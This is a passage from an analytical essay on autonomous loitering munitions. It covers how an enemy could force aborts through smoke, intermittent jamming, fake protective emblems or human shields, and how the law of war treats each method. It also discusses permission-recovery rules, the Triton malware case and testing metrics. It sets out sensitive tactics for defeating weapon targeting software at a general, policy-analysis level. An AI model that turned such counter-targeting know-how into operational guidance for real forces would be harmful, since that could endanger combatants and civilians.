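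Three results could change that judgment. A certificate covering physical changes to a vehicle seen from the air, such as any printed panel up to a stated size, would prove the claim about trucks, which now rests on a record of failed attacks. Research on patches could show whether accepting aborts increases protection against a visible disguise by more than the factor of two that applies to small changes. And a long trial in which a well-funded team attacked captured munitions, with its budget rising until it succeeded or the organisers gave up, would show how much an induced strike costs an enemy. If the enemies the army expects to fight could not afford it, officials could defend a strict limit.

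*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that methods developed for cars, factories and energy networks still need validation against a real adversary before armed forces rely on them. It proposes adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027, an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029, and trials under real operating conditions by 2030. The benchmark would be much more useful here if it reported induced strikes and induced aborts separately, for attackers with equal budgets, instead of giving a single score.

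## Can an enemy exploit the abort rule itself?

A device that can block a strike but never start one makes the village safer, but it gives the enemy one more way to save the radar. The munition dives only if it is inside its box, within its forty minutes, picking up the radar's transmissions, and has identified its target with enough confidence. An enemy can force an abort by making any one of these conditions fail, and will choose the easiest. The conditions won't stay secret for long. Directive 3000.09 publicly requires a weapon to stop when it cannot finish within its limits, and an enemy can also watch munitions break off their dives or take apart one that came down intact.

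How an enemy could trigger an abort depends on how the developers wrote the abort condition. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a hypothetical weapon that stays locked unless it detects an enemy attack, and note that the enemy would try to keep it locked. They suggest that jamming a signal is often easier than forging an authenticated one, but that physical sensors, such as those that detect radar or seismic waves, may be easier to trigger falsely than to evade completely.

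The same distinction applies to the radar munition. If it needs an operator's coded message to continue, the enemy can cause an abort by jamming but would find it hard to forge the message and cause a strike. If it must abort when it detects a red cross, the enemy can cause an abort by painting one.

### Smoke and the engagement threshold

The engagement threshold is an easy condition to attack, because almost anything that degrades the image can lower a real radar's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software sums up its evidence for "radar" in a single score. Scores average 0 for village trucks and 3 for real radars, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If trucks and radars are equally common, a cut-off of 2.2 corresponds to about 90% confidence in clear air, 3.0 to 99% and 3.8 to 99.9%. The enemy then covers the hill in smoke, which hides half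 of what distinguishes a radar from a truck, so the radar's average score falls to 1.5.

| Engagement threshold | Trucks struck per 1,000 | Radars spared per 1,000 in clear air | Radars spared per 1,000 in smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14 | 212 | 758 |
| 0.99 | 1.3 | 500 | 933 |
| 0.999 | 0.07 | 788 | 989 |

Each step up the table's first column cuts wrongful strikes by a factor of ten or more, but it also makes the munition abort more often and the smoke more useful to the enemy. At 0.90, the commander needs about 4 munitions on average to hit one radar through the smoke, compared with 1.3 in clear air. At 0.99, the smoke raises the average from 2 to 15, and at 0.999 from about 5 to 93.

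The commander will be tempted to lower the threshold. To hit as many radars in smoke as the munition hits in clear air at the 0.90 threshold, the cut-off would have to fall from 2.2 to 0.7, and the munition would then strike 242 of every 1,000 trucks instead of 14. The decision rule that weighs the harm a surviving radar does may seem to justify lowering the threshold somewhat. An enemy who wants film of a burning truck could begin with smoke and wait for the commander to lower it. A minimum threshold that nobody can lower in the field would prevent this.

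The example assumes that smoke does not change the trucks' scores, but a noisy image might spread them out. If their spread doubled, the munition would strike about 136 trucks in 1,000 at the 0.90 setting, and the threshold would no longer protect people as intended. So the munition also has to check whether its sensors are working, and it must not be allowed to strike when they are not.

### Quick to stop, slow to resume

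Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, examined what should happen next in an article that the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy published on 19 August 2026. He writes that only commanders and operators have legal authority. But a weapon's software always has a permission state, the set of actions it may carry out without new human input, and an enemy can attack that state.

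In his example, a loitering munition loses its data link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so its software correctly withdraws permission to strike. Then one measure recovers, perhaps because a clean position update arrives or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If that alone restores full permission, the enemy can influence when the munition may strike. Over the village, for instance, a jamming crew could keep the munition from striking while it passed the radar, then stop jamming when it reached a truck that looked like a radar.

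The software might also switch back and forth whenever the evidence hovers near a limit, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Engineers prevent this in physical systems with hysteresis, which means setting separate limits for switching off and on. For example, a thermostat that starts the heating at 19 degrees and stops it at 21 does not keep switching on and off at 20. Oktenli wants weapons to work the same way, with permissions that shrink at once when a mandatory condition fails and return only after some combination of lasting evidence, independent confirmation and new operator input.

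He would have developers write this down in four parts. The first would state what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating and transmitting to tracking and striking a target, so that lawyers and commanders can review those conditions before fielding. The second would set separate rules for losing and regaining a permission, so that one clean frame can't cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones.

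Under the third part, a recovered permission lapses if the evidence it was based on changes before the strike, including the target track, the navigation solution or the software version. Under the fourth, testers would test the recovery rule by trying to make the weapon regain its permissions too early. Oktenli sets no waiting time, because a gun defending a base against a mass of missiles needs a different rule from a munition searching near civilians.

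Slow recovery has a drawback that his article does not analyze in detail. Suppose the munition checks its sensors every second and the enemy jams them for one second in every ten.

| Unbroken clean seconds needed before permission returns | Share of the time with permission to strike | Longest spell with permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 seconds |
| 5 | 40% | 4 seconds |
| 9 or more | 0% | None |

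Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He uses this to argue against letting weapons recover too quickly, but it is also a reason not to make them recover too slowly. If a munition must wait nine seconds after jamming ends before it resumes its attack, an enemy can keep it stopped by jamming for one second in every ten.

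Developers can reduce this problem by requiring mostly clean seconds instead of an unbroken clean run. If permission returned in any clean second when at least 25 of the last 30 seconds, counting that one, had been clean, the one-in-ten jammer would block the munition only during the jammed seconds. A munition that had just spent thirty seconds in smoke would still have to wait 25 seconds, so a brief clearing over a truck would not restore permission.

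Permissions that shrink at once also cause a problem during the dive. If the dive takes eight seconds and a single bad second breaks it off, an enemy can stop every attack by sending a pulse every seven seconds, whatever the recovery rule. Letting the munition continue through one bad second would fix that, but the enemy would then know that one second of false data won't trigger an abort. Designers might accept this risk for the position fix, which can't change much in a second, but not for the target's identity, which can change in that time if the tracker jumps to another vehicle.

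### The sanctuary objection

If an enemy knows that poor sensing narrows a weapon's permissions, it can jam continuously and make the area around the radar a sanctuary. Oktenli raises this objection and gives two answers. The first is that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and links, and keeping full permission does not defeat that attack. A weapon that does so, he writes, "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

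His second answer is a degraded mode that the army designs before the mission, in which a munition loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A munition that is no longer allowed to strike could still navigate, observe, track a target, change position, relay data or return to a chosen area. In other cases, it could still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need outside confirmation to attack others.

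For the radar munition, this would make satellite jamming alone a poor defence. The munition could still work out that it was inside the box by measuring its own movements, detect the radar's transmissions and match the radar's shape on camera. It might then strike the radar without outside confirmation, but it would need a person's confirmation before striking a missile launcher that transmits nothing. To create a sanctuary, the enemy would have to keep defeating at least one source of evidence that the strike still requires.

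An enemy can exploit the abort rule by switching off the radar. A silent radar doesn't endanger aircraft, but the enemy can turn it back on once the munition's battery is empty. The other retained functions help less than they seem to. Tracking the radar helps only if the jamming stops before the munition's forty minutes are up, and to relay data, the munition must first fly to where its radio works.

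Oktenli's reply is good against anyone who would leave the munition with full permission to strike. It is much weaker against someone who says that the radar will survive and helicopter crews will be harmed as a result. He argues from design principles and reports no trials, so the article gives no figure for how much of a sanctuary would remain. His claim that some strikes can continue safely also needs evidence that the remaining sensors are independent.

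The army may do better to attack the jammer than to change the munition. A jammer that transmits all day reveals roughly where it is, and artillery can attack it. This is much less promising against a crew that transmits for one second in ten, or where no other weapon is in range. In those cases, an enemy that can cheaply keep triggering the abort rule denies the army the second attempt that the case for tolerating induced aborts relies on.

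### Radars that look protected

An enemy can also trigger the abort rule by making the radar look like a legally protected object or by putting civilians beside it. Additional Protocol I restricts some of these methods, and the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library has the full text.

| What the enemy does | Why the munition aborts | What Additional Protocol I provides |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the radar with camouflage netting | The score falls below the threshold | Article 37(2) allows it as a ruse of war |
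| Paints a red cross on the radar | The software treats it as medical | Article 38 bans it, even if nobody is hurt |
| Disguises the radar as a bread van | The software treats it as civilian | Article 37(1) bans killing, injuring or capturing by this means |
| Gives the radar the launching army's own markings | The software treats it as friendly | Article 39(2) bans it when it serves to protect military operations |
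| Parks villagers' vans, with people in them, around the radar | The software detects civilians nearby | Article 51(7) bans it |
| Sets out dummies that the software takes for civilians | The software detects civilians nearby | Article 51(7) concerns real civilians, so it does not clearly apply |

Article 37 defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to believe that the law obliges them to protect you, intending to betray that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples. But the article forbids only killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy, so a crew that disguises its radar as a bread van only to survive seems to fall outside the ban. If the disguised radar then guides a missile into a helicopter, lawyers could disagree about whether the crew killed by perfidy, because the pilot may never have seen the van and so may not have been deceived by it.

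The definition is harder to apply to software, because it refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and a munition's recogniser has no beliefs. One could reply that the trick deceives the commander, who launched the munition expecting it to spare protected objects. An enemy might also mark a radar with a pattern that looks like a scribble to people but that the munition's software classifies as a red cross. Article 38 leaves unclear whether that counts as using the emblem, since nobody who looked at the radar would see one.

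The law on human shielding is clearer and demands more of the attacker. Article 51(7) forbids a party to use the presence or movement of civilians to make a place immune from attack. Under Article 51(8), a breach does not release the other side from its duties, so an army can't order its munitions to ignore civilians because the enemy put them there. The attacker must still apply the usual test of excessive civilian harm, and may strike if the attack passes it.

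The munition can't apply that test, so its developers would probably give it a simpler rule, such as aborting if any civilian vehicle is within 50 metres. Two parked vans would then protect the radar for as long as they stayed, even when a commander could lawfully have accepted some risk to stop it shooting down aircraft. Such a rule makes shielding more effective than the law does. Commanders could narrow the difference by setting the distance for each mission or by sending a weapon with a smaller warhead.

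These rules probably deter most where a breach is easy to see and the enemy cares who sees it. A photograph of a red cross on a radar truck is more embarrassing than a photograph of smoke. Human Rights Voices' *Rule 97. Human Shields* records that the Geneva Conventions and the statute of the International Criminal Court also ban human shields, so a commander who orders their use risks prosecution. But a radar crew with a munition overhead may care more about surviving the next minute than about a trial years later.

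Some methods break no rule, and Protocol I does not bind every state. Iran, Pakistan and the United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign, according to Cliffipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Those states still have other obligations, including the Geneva Conventions themselves.

If an enemy keeps using false ambulances to trigger aborts, officers will also want software that no longer spares ambulances, even though the next one may be real. Cross-checking the emblem against other sources, as in the humanitarian network described in the opening section, is better than dropping the rule.

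### An abort as an alarm

An abort induced by the enemy is a loss for the army, but it can also reveal that somebody is interfering with its weapons. A shutdown exposed interference in this way in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast.

The plant's safety controllers were computers that shut equipment down when they detected dangerous conditions. According to E&E News, such controllers work like a household circuit breaker and act without waiting for a person. Hackers planted malware, now known as Triton, on some of them. US prosecutors allege that it was meant to disable the safety system while everything looked normal, which would have let the hackers damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers carried out two emergency shutdowns, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian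 Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.

After the first shutdown, on a Saturday in June, specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller that had tripped and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the later incident, said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the review covered mechanical and engineering faults but not hacking. He called it a missed opportunity. On 4 August the controllers tripped again, and the malware had now reached six of them, up from one. Engineers searched more widely, noticed unusual network traffic and called in the team that found Triton. Each outage lasted about a week.

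The second shutdown alerted the plant's engineers to the attack because they investigated it as a possible attack. According to the US *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the controllers shut down safely when a check on their code failed, and an internal investigation then uncovered the malware. The first shutdown had been just as safe, but it alerted no one to the attack because the people who examined it were looking for a broken part.

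This suggests that an army which tolerates aborts should still investigate them. An attempt to make the munition strike a truck may fail halfway and appear only as an abort. If officers have learned to treat aborts as a normal result of safety precautions, they will discard the evidence, much as the plant did in June.

It is harder to find out what happened to a munition than to a refinery, though. Petro Rabigh's engineers could take the controller to a laboratory, but a munition usually comes down on ground the enemy holds, sometimes after destroying itself, and its radio may be jammed. Unless it flies home, or stores a short record and sends it when the link returns, the army learns only that it did not hit.

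Even then, a change in the number of aborts can be informative. In the smoke example with a threshold of 0.90, about 21% of munitions abort in clear air and 76% in smoke. If commanders raised the alarm whenever at least four out of five munitions aborted, they would raise a false alarm in fewer than one clear-air batch in a hundred and would detect the smoke about two times in three. At a threshold of 0.999, 79% abort in clear air, so all five abort in about three ordinary batches out of ten and commanders can learn very little from the count. A very cautious munition therefore gives a poorer warning of an attack, as well as hitting fewer radars. The batch figures assume that the five flights are independent.

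An enemy can also learn from aborts. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that, according to the indictment, the accused hacker returned to the company's network several weeks after the second shutdown to find out how the refinery had responded. A radar crew doesn't need network access, because it can watch which munitions turn away and when.

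Triton also suggests that an enemy who can cause a harmless stop may not settle for one. The security firm FireEye, quoted in Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, noted that the attacker could have shut the plant down with a simple halt command. Instead, the attacker spent months trying to install working code on the safety controllers, which suggested a goal far more dangerous than a shutdown. The case involved a refinery and one group of hackers, so it can't show what an enemy would do to a weapon.

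### Recording permissions as well as hits

A trial that counts only hits and misses can't show whether an enemy is controlling the abort rule. Two munitions might each abort in six of ten test flights through smoke. One loses its permission to strike within a second of entering the smoke and regains it only in clear air. The other keeps permission for twelve seconds after its camera goes blind, and aborts only because nothing in the blurred picture happens to score highly enough. Their results are identical, but the second could have struck a truck while its camera was blind.

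Oktenli proposes that testers plot a munition's permissions throughout the attack. He notes that the Pentagon's testing manual does not yet make this a standard measurement. Testers would record, second by second, what the munition was allowed to do, what its sensors reported and what was really in front of it. They could then see whether its permissions shrank when they should have, whether they returned too soon, and whether old evidence carried over after a software change.

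Testers should record how much jamming the enemy needs to exploit the abort rule. They could vary the share of time they jam and find the smallest share that keeps the munition from ever completing a dive. If that share were 90%, the jammer would have to transmit almost constantly and the army could hunt it, so the rule would be hard to exploit and tolerating induced aborts would be easier to defend. If it were 10%, a crew could protect a radar for weeks with little jamming, and officials should not approve the munition for missions where no other weapon can reach the target.

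They would need a second figure from the same flights: how often permission returned while the evidence was still bad, especially while a truck or a friendly vehicle was in view. Changing the recovery time would usually move the two figures in opposite directions, and developers could show officials the whole range before anyone chose a setting. The same trial should include painted emblems, parked vans and dummies, with inert warheads and no people in the vans, because an enemy who can't jam the munition may still be able to make it abort its attack on the radar.
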